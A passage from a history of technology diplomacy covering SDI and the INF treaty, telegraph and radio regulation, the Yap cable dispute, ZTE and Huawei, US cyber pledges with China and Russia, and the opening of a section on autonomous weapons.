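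Reagan said he had promised Americans he would not give up SDI, and he asked Gorbachev to drop the word "laboratory" as a favour. Gorbachev answered that this was a matter of principle, and that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he cut his missiles while letting the Americans test in space. The meeting ended without an agreement.

Neither side had defined "laboratory" or settled whether the word covered an outdoor test range or a small experiment on a satellite. Soviet negotiators later suggested allowing some devices in space below set limits. Restricting SDI to laboratory testing for ten years might not have slowed it much. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists would need a decade or more of research to judge whether lasers and particle beams could work as missile defences. Reagan's advisers worried more that Congress might well stop funding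 a system that nobody was allowed to test.

### Did SDI help or hinder?

Reagan's supporters argue that SDI brought the Soviet Union back to arms talks. The timing supports them, because Moscow had walked out over the missiles in Europe and returned in 1985 for negotiations whose declared aims included preventing an arms race in space. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev also made all his concessions conditional on limiting SDI. But he had other reasons to want cuts, including a weak economy, the cost of the armed forces and the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant six months earlier. His scientists had also advised that the Soviet Union could defeat a space defence fairly cheaply with decoys and extra warheads.

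The opposite claim, that SDI blocked a much larger deal, is plainly true of the text under negotiation, but it is less certain that such a deal would have survived. Reagan had not consulted his military chiefs about giving up ballistic missiles, and the chairman, Admiral William Crowe, warned him two weeks later that it would be very risky. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher flew to see him in November to make sure that NATO would still rely on nuclear deterrence. The Senate would also have had to approve any treaty. The promise to abolish the missiles would probably have collapsed, while the cut to 6,000 warheads had a much better chance.

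Nixon had been willing to give up most of Safeguard, his missile defence system, in exchange for limits on Soviet weapons. Reagan believed in SDI and would not trade it, so the pressure it put on Gorbachev could bring offers but not an agreement.

### The INF Treaty

Gorbachev had insisted at Reykjavik that the proposals be accepted only as a package. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom he had released from internal exile in December 1986, argued at a Moscow forum the following February that this was a mistake. Sakharov thought a space defence would be expensive and easy to overcome, so the Soviet Union could safely cut its missiles without waiting for limits on SDI. Some of Gorbachev's advisers recommended the same course. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate on medium-range missiles separately.

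The two sides had settled most of the terms on intermediate-range missiles in Iceland, so they moved quickly. During 1987 they agreed to give up the 100 warheads each would have kept and to include shorter-range missiles as well. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December. It required them to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

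A complete ban was easier to check than a ceiling, because any missile of the forbidden kind was a violation. The Soviet government also accepted on-site inspection, which Khrushchev had refused in 1963. American inspectors visited Soviet bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch at the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

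A treaty on long-range weapons took longer. In 1989 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that a new agreement on space defences come first, and in 1991 the two countries signed the START treaty. It set limits of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, which Nitze and Akhromeyev had worked out overnight in Reykjavik. The SDI programme had put no weapons into orbit when the Clinton administration closed it in 1993.

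## Telecommunications, from the telegraph to 5G

National leaders dealt with nuclear bombs, missile defences and satellites early in their development. Telecommunications have carried military orders, diplomatic messages and business since the 1840s, but engineers and postal officials have settled most of the international disputes about them. Leaders rarely had to discuss how the networks worked, even when they relied on them, as with the Moscow-Washington hotline. The main exceptions are the disputes over a Pacific cable station after the First World War and, a century later, over the Chinese equipment makers ZTE and Huawei.

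### Why countries agreed on the telegraph

By the early 1860s several overlapping agreements governed telegrams in Europe, so one message might fall under different rules as it crossed the continent. Emperor Napoleon III of France invited other governments to a conference in Paris, which opened on 1 March 1865. According to ITU's *The 1865 International Telegraph Conference*, twenty states took part and left the drafting to a committee made up mostly of the directors of national telegraph services. Over sixteen meetings, the committee set a standard charge for each country, priced international messages in French francs and required Morse code and its instruments. The delegates signed the International Telegraph Convention on 17 May. Britain stayed away because private companies owned its telegraphs, but the others expected it to follow the rules in practice.

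Denmark signed the 1865 International Telegraph Convention alongside Prussia and Austria, which it had fought only the year before. What each country stood to lose helps explain why. Suppose countries A and B use different telegraph equipment. Each gains 3 points if their lines connect and 1 point if it keeps its own equipment. If both adopt A's equipment, A gets 4 points and B gets 3. If each keeps its own, the lines don't connect and each gets only 1. They may disagree over whose equipment to adopt, but once they have chosen A's, B would lose 2 points by switching back, so nobody needs to inspect B. Under the Baruch Plan, by contrast, a country would have gained by secretly building a bomb.

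States can still quarrel bitterly over whose equipment to use. In *Global Communications and National Power*, Krasner argues that all states would be worse off without common rules for communications, but that many sets of rules would work, and each favours some states over others. Bargaining power mostly determines which set states adopt, and new technologies reopen the argument by shifting that power.

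### Marconi and the Berlin conferences

Guglielmo Marconi's London-based company made wireless equipment and ran stations that exchanged messages only with ships carrying Marconi sets. In 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, sailed home from the United States on a ship with German equipment. A Marconi station near the Isle of Wight answered the ship, then discovered the rival equipment and refused the ship's message. Emperor Wilhelm II then called an international conference, according to *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (1903) by Waterbury, one of the American delegates.

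Besides the insult, the emperor had to worry about British control of communications. British companies already owned most of the world's submarine cables, and if Britain controlled wireless as well, German ships would depend on a rival. He left the work to his postal department, which opened the talks in Berlin in August 1903. The department's under-secretary proposed that coastal stations accept messages from any ship, whatever its equipment. The British delegate replied that the Post Office's legal monopoly did not extend beyond territorial waters, so his government would need a new law to control Marconi. The French delegate answered that the longer governments waited, the more established interests they would have to harm. These exchanges appear in the minutes, ITU's *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy*. Seven delegations endorsed the German principle. Italy, which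 had a fourteen-year contract with Marconi, opposed it, and Britain sided with Italy.

A second conference met in Berlin in October 1906 to write a treaty. Tower (1906), in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*, reported that the American delegation refused to weaken the duty to exchange messages. Britain and Italy claimed that different systems could not work together reliably. The Americans answered that their navy was using eight systems at once and was satisfied with the results.

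The conference kept the principle and gave Britain two ways around its contracts. A government could exempt some coastal stations if it provided others to serve the same area. The duty of ships to answer each other went into a separate agreement, which Britain did not have to sign. Naval and military stations had to follow only the rules on interference and distress calls. Governments were thus able to regulate commercial radio by exempting the uses they cared about most, much as they later left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban. Another conference, in London in 1912, required ships to answer each other, a few months after the *Titanic* sank.

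### Sharing the airwaves in the Cold War

The telegraph and radio unions merged to form the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which took that name in 1932 and became a United Nations agency in 1947. In *The ITU as Actor, Arena, and Antenna of Techno-Diplomacy*, Balbi and Fickers describe a community of engineers and officials who met for years, often informally, and had to learn both diplomacy and some engineering.

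The Cold War tested this arrangement, because both sides broadcast propaganda across Europe on frequencies the ITU was supposed to share out. *Property rights on a Cold War battlefield* (Henrich-Franke, 2011) describes the 1948 Copenhagen conference, where European governments asked for about 500 places on the long and medium waves and the plan had room for 246. The Soviet bloc voted together and got what it wanted. Germany, which had no delegation, got very little. The United States, which was broadcasting on fourteen medium-wave frequencies from its zone of Germany, refused to accept the plan.

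After the plan took effect in March 1950, American stations tried not to disturb Western Europe but disregarded the frequencies assigned to the East. Some transmitted at 1,000 kilowatts on channels reserved for the Soviet Union. That summer, stations in the American zone caused nearly two-thirds of the serious interference in Europe. The Soviet Union protested to the ITU without result and then began breaking the plan too.

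The system survived even though the ITU could not shut down a station or remove its frequency from the register without its government's consent. Countries can hear interference at once, so they know when a neighbour has broken the rules, and switching off the transmitter ends the interference. Western European postal officials also made room for extra stations by having them share channels at low power. Ireland, for example, let a German broadcaster use its frequency.

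The rules also kept the most political question out. The ITU regulated frequencies and equipment but never the content of programmes, and it protected a station only within its own country. A government could therefore complain that foreign propaganda was drowning out its own stations, and officials could settle that complaint by changing a frequency. It could not claim a right to be heard abroad, which officials could not have settled.

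### Yap, 1919 to 1922

Balbi and Fickers note that the telegraph union largely failed to regulate submarine cables, which remained in private hands. Whoever controls the place where a cable comes ashore can read the messages, delay them or refuse to let anyone else land a cable there.

German cables ran from Yap, a small island in the western Pacific, to Guam, Shanghai and the Dutch East Indies. Japan seized the island from Germany in 1914. According to Maga's *Prelude to War*, the US Navy tried in 1915 to tap Japanese messages passing through American-held Guam, and the Japanese, who suspected this, moved most of their traffic to Yap.

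At the Paris peace conference in 1919, ministers could not agree on the peace treaty's article about cables and referred it to the heads of government, according to U.S. State Department minutes. President Woodrow Wilson accepted Japanese control of Germany's northern Pacific islands but wanted Yap under international administration. He said so, but he put nothing in writing and changed the subject. When senators questioned him that August, he only partly remembered the matter and described Yap as a little island he had not heard of before. Japan received the islands with no exception for Yap, and Britain and France sided with Japan.

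The next secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, took up the matter in 1921. He told the Japanese ambassador, Kijuro Shidehara, that the United States wanted no territory, only equal rights in present and future cables and in radio. Shidehara replied that the Japanese public already regarded Yap as Japan's and that giving it up would be humiliating, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1921). But he suggested that Japan might open the island to everyone's cables. Hughes wanted to settle the dispute before the Washington Naval Conference opened in November, and the two men agreed on most of the terms by September. During the conference, a cable from Tokyo broke, and the two governments agreed to route messages between Washington and Tokyo through Yap.

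Hughes and Shidehara signed the treaty on 11 February 1922. Japan kept Yap, and Americans could land and operate cables there on equal terms, without licences, taxes or censorship. Gregory (1922), in *The Treaty as to Yap and the Mandated North Pacific Islands*, records that the Senate approved it by 67 votes to 22. The treaty ended Japan's power to exclude or read American traffic, leaving only ordinary business between two cable operators. The dispute had gone to the leaders in Paris, but a minister and an ambassador settled it. Maga thinks it might have led to war, though he also shows that the US Navy did not want one.

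### ZTE, 2018

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, depended on American components. In 2017 it admitted evading American sanctions on Iran and North Korea and paid $892 million in penalties. The Commerce Department also imposed a seven-year ban on buying American goods, but suspended it on the condition that ZTE commit no further violations.

On 15 April 2018 the department imposed the ban after learning that ZTE had paid bonuses to employees it was supposed to punish. By early May the company had stopped its main operations. On 13 May President Donald Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, because too many Chinese jobs had been lost. He did so against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). The next day he linked the decision to the trade deal he was negotiating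 and to his personal relationship with Xi. John Bolton, then his national security adviser, later wrote in a hostile memoir that Xi had offered to owe Trump a favour.

Under a new settlement in June, ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American-chosen compliance monitors. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, stressed that the government could still close the company down if it misbehaved, according to Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018). The Senate voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped that provision from the final bill and barred federal agencies from buying ZTE or Huawei equipment. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 13 July, according to Crowell & Moring's *ZTE Back in Business as Commerce Department Lifts Denial Order* (2018).

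The ban had punished a company for breaking sanctions. Fines and monitors are a normal way to end such a case, but it was unusual for a foreign leader to obtain that outcome.

### Huawei and the road through Osaka

American officials had a different worry about Huawei, which was larger than ZTE. They feared that Beijing could use the company to spy or to disrupt a network in a crisis. Huawei was a leading supplier of fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, which governments expected to connect factories, vehicles and power systems as well as phones. A supplier maintains its equipment and updates its software for years, and a Chinese law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Huawei said it would never help Beijing do either, and the United States published no proof that the company had planted a backdoor in a 5G network.

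| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2018 | Canada arrests Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at American request; Trump and Xi agree on a tariff truce in Buenos Aires the same day |
| 11 December 2018 | Trump says he might intervene in her case if it helped the trade talks |
| 28 January 2019 | The United States announces charges against Huawei of bank fraud, sanctions violations and theft of trade secrets |
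| 15 May 2019 | The Commerce Department announces that American firms will need a licence to supply Huawei |
| 20 May 2019 | It allows some existing business to continue for 90 days, and later extends this |
| 29 June 2019 | Trump meets Xi at the G20 summit in Osaka and promises to allow more sales to Huawei |
| 15 January 2020 | The two countries sign a trade deal without settling Huawei; China promises to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years |
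| 15 May 2020 | The United States restricts foreign factories from using American technology to make Huawei's chips |
| 24 September 2021 | Meng goes home after a deal with American prosecutors |

A week after the May 2019 restrictions, Trump called Huawei very dangerous but said in the same answer that it might be part of a trade deal. In Osaka he said American companies could sell it equipment that posed no great national security problem, and that he would leave the rest until the end of the trade talks. He and Xi Jinping also put off new tariffs. Trump's economic adviser, Larry Kudlow, said the next day that Huawei had not received a general amnesty. It remained on the trade blacklist, and officials began granting some licences in November.

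### Britain changes its mind

The United States also disagreed about Huawei with Britain, its closest ally. In January 2020 the British government barred Huawei from the core of the country's 5G networks, the part that directs traffic and checks users' identities, but allowed it to supply up to 35 percent of the outer part, mainly masts and antennas. British security officials had examined Huawei's software for years and found poor engineering, which they did not attribute to the Chinese state. They thought they could contain the risk. Australia had already excluded Huawei, partly because its experts expected 5G to move sensitive functions out of the core, which would leave no part of the network safe for Huawei to supply. Trump pressed Prime Minister Boris Johnson to exclude Huawei too, without success.

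American appeals had not persuaded Britain to ban Huawei's 5G equipment, but the chip restrictions of May 2020 did. Washington used its control over chipmaking to make Huawei a less reliable supplier, without convincing London that the company was a Chinese weapon. Huawei would have to replace well-understood components with others that British experts could not vouch for. On 14 July Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had by 2027. Ministers expected that year's decisions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

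### The price of bargaining over security

Trump's willingness to bargain over Huawei weakened the American case abroad, because officials were telling allies that no deal could make the company safe while he was suggesting one. Meng's lawyers argued in a Canadian court that his remarks had turned her into a bargaining chip, but the case ended before the judge ruled. China detained two Canadians nine days after her arrest and released them on the day she left Canada, though it had denied any connection.

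Beijing also had good reason to treat later restrictions as negotiable. It announced a blacklist of foreign companies two weeks after the measures against Huawei and put more money into making its own chips. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29 percent in 2021, but in 2023 the company released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. China would probably have sought independence from American suppliers anyway, but ZTE's near-collapse showed how urgent this was, and the reprieve gave China time to work on it.

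Bargaining brought some gains. ZTE paid heavily, and the promise at Osaka helped restart the trade talks. But the trade deal included no settlement on Huawei, and Congress had begun writing restrictions into law, where a president could not easily bargain them away. The same dispute over whether a security measure can be traded for concessions returned with export controls on AI chips.

### Does control of the network explain it?

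The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published an influential account of this kind of power, *Weaponized Interdependence*, in 2019. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users want to join where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the domestic laws and agencies to use it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main examples are the internet, much of whose traffic passed through American territory and companies, and SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system for banks. The United States obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money after 2001, and American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

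Critics object that this power weakens with use, because threatened states build alternatives. Farrell and Newman accept that targets will try, so the dispute is over how fast they can succeed. Huawei's recovery suggests that several years may be enough for some products, at a high cost. Critics also doubt that many industries have a true chokepoint, and point out that private firms own most hubs and lose customers when governments use those hubs for coercion. The power to hurt a country also doesn't guarantee concessions. The United States nearly destroyed ZTE and badly damaged Huawei without getting China to change its wider economic policies.

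Control of a telecommunications network seems to become a matter for leaders when the weaker side can offer or withhold something valuable in return, as China could with its market in 2018 and 2019, and when technical rules cannot separate the politics from the connection. Power over another state is not enough by itself. Yap and the fear of Huawei both involved such power through control of a network. So did ZTE, if control includes the parts from which networks are built, since the United States had no control over ZTE's networks. But Britain dominated the world's cables before 1914, and cut Germany's on the first day of their war, without this ever becoming the business of a summit. Its rivals could offer little to make it share, so they laid their own cables and turned to radio. During the Cold War, powerful transmitters let each bloc broadcast into the other's homes, but postal officials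 continued to handle the frequencies.

Even then, engineers still do much of the work. After the Commerce Department blacklisted Huawei, American companies held back from committees that set 5G standards, because sharing technical information with Huawei's engineers there might have been illegal. In June 2020 the department changed its rules so that the companies could take part again.

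## Cyber-espionage and ransomware, 2013 to 2022

In roughly the same years as the disputes over ZTE and Huawei network equipment, presidents also argued about hacking. In 2015 Xi Jinping promised Barack Obama that China would not steal trade secrets to help its companies. In 2021 Vladimir Putin and Joe Biden agreed to hold talks on criminals who hack companies from abroad. Earlier arms-control agreements had mostly limited things that the other side could observe from outside, such as missile silos and nuclear explosions. A hacking tool is a file that its owner can copy in seconds and store anywhere, so neither side could count the other's tools.

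### Sunnylands and the Snowden disclosures

American officials had complained for years about Chinese hackers, but most of their evidence was secret. On 18 February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a report that traced thefts from 141 organisations to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, in Shanghai. The government could now argue its case in public without revealing its sources. The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations irresponsible. Two leading members of the congressional intelligence committees backed the findings, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, which had by then bought Mandiant.

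Obama raised the thefts with Xi on 7 and 8 June 2013 at Sunnylands, an estate in California. A few days earlier, newspapers had begun publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), that described American surveillance and hacking around the world. Xi said publicly that China was a victim of hacking too. The two leaders agreed to work together to reduce a group of greenhouse gases but settled nothing about hacking. FireEye believes Snowden's disclosures weakened the American position.

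The United States accepted that governments spy on each other for security reasons, and did so itself, but it objected to governments stealing business secrets to help their own companies. Beijing had reason to be sceptical, particularly after documents published in March 2014 described how the NSA had entered Huawei's servers. American officials replied that the agency did not pass what it found to American companies. The distinction between security and commercial espionage is real, but it also suited the United States, whose companies had more secrets to lose than to gain.

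### From indictments to a threat of sanctions

On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398 with stealing from American companies, including U.S. Steel and Westinghouse, which designs nuclear reactors. The United States had never charged foreign officials with commercial hacking, and it had no realistic chance of arresting the officers. China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues.

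In mid-2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the US government's staff records, disclosed that hackers had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people, the largest known theft of American government records. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, and China denied responsibility. But Clapper also treated the theft as normal spying, saying that American agencies would have done the same given the chance.

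In April 2015 Obama signed an order that gave the government a more practical tool than indictments, allowing it to freeze the property of anyone responsible for serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. The Washington Post reported on 30 August that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies and individuals, less than four weeks before Xi was due in Washington for his first state visit. On 16 September Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

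By then Xi had sent a special envoy, Meng Jianzhu, who headed the Communist Party commission that oversees the police, the courts and the security services. Meng was in Washington from 9 to 12 September, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). The Diplomat (2015) reported that his delegation included officials from the ministries of public security, state security and justice and from the internet regulator. Meng outranked them all, so he could negotiate for the agencies whose conduct was at issue. Afterwards China Daily (2015) announced an "important consensus" on fighting cybercrime, and the Obama administration held back its sanctions.

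### The pledge of September 2015

Obama and Xi announced the result at the White House on 25 September. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies or industries a competitive advantage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015). The ban covered trade secrets and other confidential business information, but it left out most of what governments do in each other's networks:

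| Activity | Under the 2015 pledge |
|---|---|
| State theft of trade secrets to help companies compete | Banned |
| State theft of the same secrets for military use | Not covered |
| Spying on officials, armed forces and government records | Not covered |
| Sabotage of networks | Not covered |
| Theft by private hackers | Banned only if a government knowingly supports it |

The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and well each side had responded, and officials could use a hotline to escalate disputed cases. A separate group of senior experts would discuss rules for state behaviour online.

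By the American account, the pledge did not require the United States to change its behavior, because it did not steal secrets for its companies. Khrushchev had complained in 1958 that Washington wanted to ban weapons it did not have, and Xi could have made a similar complaint. He accepted the pledge anyway, most likely because sanctions just before or after a state visit would have humiliated him and harmed Chinese companies. The pledge was also easy to make because China had always claimed to behave that way.

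At his joint press conference with Xi, Obama said the question was now "are words followed by actions?" and kept the option of sanctions. Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this, according to the White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Xi made a similar promise to Britain in October, and the G20 leaders, including China's, endorsed the rule in November.

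### Counting break-ins

In June 2016, FireEye published the best-known study of whether China kept its word. Its analysts examined break-ins by 72 groups that they believed were based in China or worked in its interests. They counted a break-in whenever an intruder entered a victim's network from outside. From early 2013 they found 262, with 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

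Active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016), security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping the pledge.

But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so FireEye treated the agreement as one of several influences. Activity fell again just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. Xi was also bringing the army's scattered hacking units under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign discouraged officers from using state equipment for private business. Published reports had exposed the hackers' methods. The indictments of May 2014 came at about the time the decline started, which is consistent with American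 pressure having mattered but does not prove it.

Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) noted that the hackers may also have become better at hiding. If investigators found 60 of 100 Chinese break-ins in one year but only six break-ins in a later year, the total might have fallen to ten, with 60 percent still detected, or stayed at 100, with only 6 percent detected. FireEye could see only what its customers and its own investigations revealed, and because intruders often go unnoticed for months, its figures for the last few months were probably too low.

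Investigators also had to work out who was responsible and why. FireEye's analysts examined the language settings in malicious software, the hours when intruders worked, and the servers that different operations shared, among other clues. Such evidence can point to a country, but it rarely shows whether a hacker was acting on government orders, and it reveals even less about motive, on which the pledge depended. Some groups took information on navigation technology that an army or a manufacturer could use equally well, and FireEye could not tell which purpose the theft served without knowing who eventually used the information.

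Continued break-ins by the 13 groups at companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after September 2015 were therefore not clear proof of a violation. In one case, intruders collected files on navigation software from an American technology company between August 2015 and March 2016. In June 2016, a senior American official said the government was not yet ready to declare China in full compliance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*. That December, after the third round of the ministerial dialogue, Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, still stressed to her Chinese visitor the importance of "fully adhering" to the commitments, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (2016).

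### The American findings of 2018

The Trump administration and China reaffirmed the pledge in October 2017, but in March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that the Chinese government was still stealing from American companies' networks. That finding helped justify the tariffs that began the trade war, so the Trade Representative had a reason to make the strongest case possible.

The evidence from other officials is harder to dismiss. Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the NSA, said in November 2018 that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically after the agreement but that China was now well outside its terms. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with working for the hacking group APT10 in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors said the group had stolen from more than 45 technology companies over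 twelve years. They said it had also broken into firms that manage other companies' computers, starting in about 2014, and used that access to reach those firms' clients.

This last method supports the view that concealment explains part of the decline. An intruder who arrives through a trusted supplier looks like the supplier, so the client's security staff may notice nothing. The 2014 defendants had been army officers, while the 2018 defendants allegedly worked with civilian intelligence. Some of the work may therefore have moved to a more careful agency when Xi reorganised the army. Most likely, careless, large-scale theft did decline, partly because of American pressure, and more selective theft continued. The decline was already under way before the pledge, which probably extended it by a year or two.

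### Three lines to Moscow

On 17 June 2013, nine days after Sunnylands, Obama and Putin agreed on confidence-building measures for cyberspace at a G8 summit in Northern Ireland. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2013) set up three ways for the two governments to talk to each other, but did not forbid any kind of hacking. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) explains the three measures in more detail.

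The American and Russian computer emergency response teams would exchange data about malicious software that seemed to come from the other country's territory. Officials with urgent questions about a serious incident could use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a link created in 1987 and staffed around the clock at the State Department and the Russian defence ministry. In a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could speak to a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council over a secure voice line that the two governments added to their 1963 hotline.

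These measures were based on the assumption that the danger was misunderstanding. For example, one government might blame the other for an attack by criminals and retaliate. A working group met that November to put the measures into practice, but in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States suspended the commission that the group belonged to.

In 2016 the Obama administration was confident that Russian intelligence had stolen emails from the Democratic Party and was using them to interfere in the presidential election. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the administration gave Moscow at least five direct warnings. Obama delivered one to Putin in person at the G20 summit in Hangzhou on 5 September, with only interpreters present. He deliberately left the consequences vague, and Putin denied the allegations.

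The last warning went through the nuclear-risk link on 31 October, a week before the vote. In the part of the message quoted by NBC News, the United States told Moscow that international law, "including the law for armed conflict", applied to actions in cyberspace. Rice told the committee that she did not see using the link as an escalation. The Russians had often objected that American complaints did not come through the proper channel, and using the link removed that objection. Each side sent four messages, but only three of the eight were substantive. In its reply, Russia denied any connection with the activity and said it had suffered some of the same attacks.

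The channel worked technically, but it could not help much because Washington was not asking what had happened. A government that did something on purpose can use a crisis line to deny it, and the US-China channel for AI incidents agreed in 2026 has the same weakness. Rice thought the warnings might have had some effect, since Russia could have done more on election day and did not, but she acknowledged that nobody could be sure.

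### Sixteen sectors at Geneva

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American East Coast, to shut down its pipeline for several days. Drivers queued for petrol, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. A few weeks later another group, REvil, attacked JBS, the world's largest meat processor. American officials believed the criminals were in Russia but did not accuse the Russian government of directing them.

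The Colonial attack made ransomware a subject for Biden's first summit with Putin, in Geneva on 16 June. Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure, from energy to water, that should be "off limits to attack". He asked how Putin would feel if criminals attacked the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, and Putin said it would matter. Biden also told him that the United States had significant cyber capabilities, and told reporters that it would use them if Russia broke these basic rules. Asked whether he trusted Putin, Biden said the issue was "self-interest and verification of self-interest", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021).

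Putin did not accept the list. PBS's *Putin holds news conference after meeting with Biden* (2021) reported that he agreed in principle to consultations, denied that his government was behind the recent attacks and said that most of the world's cyberattacks came from the United States. The list came from an American domestic policy that counts finance, farming, communications and most large factories as critical, so it covered a large share of the economy. A shorter list would have been easier to defend, but it might have suggested that everything else was a permitted target.

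A working group under Anne Neuberger of the US National Security Council and Oleg Khramov of Russia's Security Council met online four times by mid-July. The Russian analyst Oleg Shakirov writes in *Mutual Warning* that the Americans wanted arrests, while Moscow wanted broader talks, including on how to protect military command systems from interference. American agencies had to decide how much they could tell Russian investigators about suspects without revealing how they knew it, and the Russians complained that they received too little to build a case. By September the two countries were again using their 1999 legal assistance treaty, which had been largely dormant for years, according to the Russian PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*.

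### The REvil arrests and the end of contact

In early July, about two weeks after the summit, REvil attacked the software company Kaseya and, through it, as many as 1,500 businesses. On 14 January 2022 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) announced that, in response to an American request, it had arrested 14 people accused of working for the group. The FSB seized 426 million roubles, large sums in dollars and euros, and 20 expensive cars, according to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a ‘dead end,’ Russian media reports*.

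That day a senior American official credited Biden's diplomacy and the channel he had set up with Putin, and said that one of those arrested was responsible for the Colonial attack (White House, *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity*, 2022). Krebs on Security (2022) reported that many experts thought the Kremlin instead wanted to ease the tension over the 100,000 troops it had massed near Ukraine. Both explanations may be partly right. The American requests supplied the names, and the crisis gave Moscow a reason to act on them that month. Russia also gave up fairly little by making the arrests, because American agencies and their partners had already hacked REvil's servers and forced the group offline, according to press reports in October 2021.

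Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. In TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia's Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*, Khramov says that the White House left the working group in March and refused to discuss protecting critical infrastructure any further. An American spokesperson confirmed that the group had not met since the war began.

The prosecutions then narrowed. In May 2022, Russian lawyers said investigators could prove only some purchases made with card details stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States, and they blamed the Americans for withholding other evidence. In October 2024, a court sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in prison, according to SecurityWeek. Four others received five-year sentences in 2025 but were released immediately for time served, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware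 gang members*.

### Attribution without verification

Attribution means identifying who carried out a particular attack, while verification would mean checking that a government was keeping its promise everywhere, including in networks where nobody had noticed an intruder. For hacking, that would require access to an intelligence agency's tools and orders, which no agency would grant because a defender who has seen a tool can usually block it. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, by contrast, an inspector could count missiles at a base without making them useless.

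A leader's pledge can still help when attribution is possible. It gives other governments an agreed standard, so they can accuse the offender of breaking its word as well as of spying. When the Justice Department announced the APT10 charges in 2018, Britain and several other allies publicly blamed China too, and British ministers cited Xi's promises. A pledge can also give a leader grounds to discipline his own agencies. That works only for hackers he controls, and FireEye doubted that Beijing directed all 72 groups, which ranged from military units to contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals.

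Promises to do something are easier to check than promises to refrain. US officials could see within hours that Russia had arrested members of REvil, whereas three years of data did not show whether China had stopped stealing. But a government can undo a visible step, as the early releases of those arrested showed, or delay it until it wants something in return.

Neither kind of promise is worth much unless breaking it brings a penalty. In 2015 the threatened penalty was specific, because Obama had signed the sanctions order and Xi's visit set a deadline. After the visit there was no comparable deadline, and proof of a violation could always be disputed. Obama never used the order against Chinese companies for stealing trade secrets. He first imposed sanctions under it in December 2016, when he amended it to sanction the Russian intelligence services for interfering in the US election.

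## Autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear launch decisions

Two drones can look identical even if one waits for a person to approve each attack and the other chooses its own targets. The difference may be only in their software, which satellite photographs can't show. Limits on military AI are therefore hard to verify, as are limits on hacking tools.

Officials began discussing weapons that choose their own targets in 2014, but by the end of 2026 they had not agreed to negotiate a treaty. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and settled on a single sentence about nuclear launch decisions, a year after they first agreed to hold talks on AI.

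### Talks by consensus

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Each type of weapon has its own protocol. In 1995 the members banned lasers designed to blind people, which armies had not yet begun to use widely. Campaigners hoped for a similar ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch called for one in 2012, and the Stop Killer Robots coalition formed the next year.
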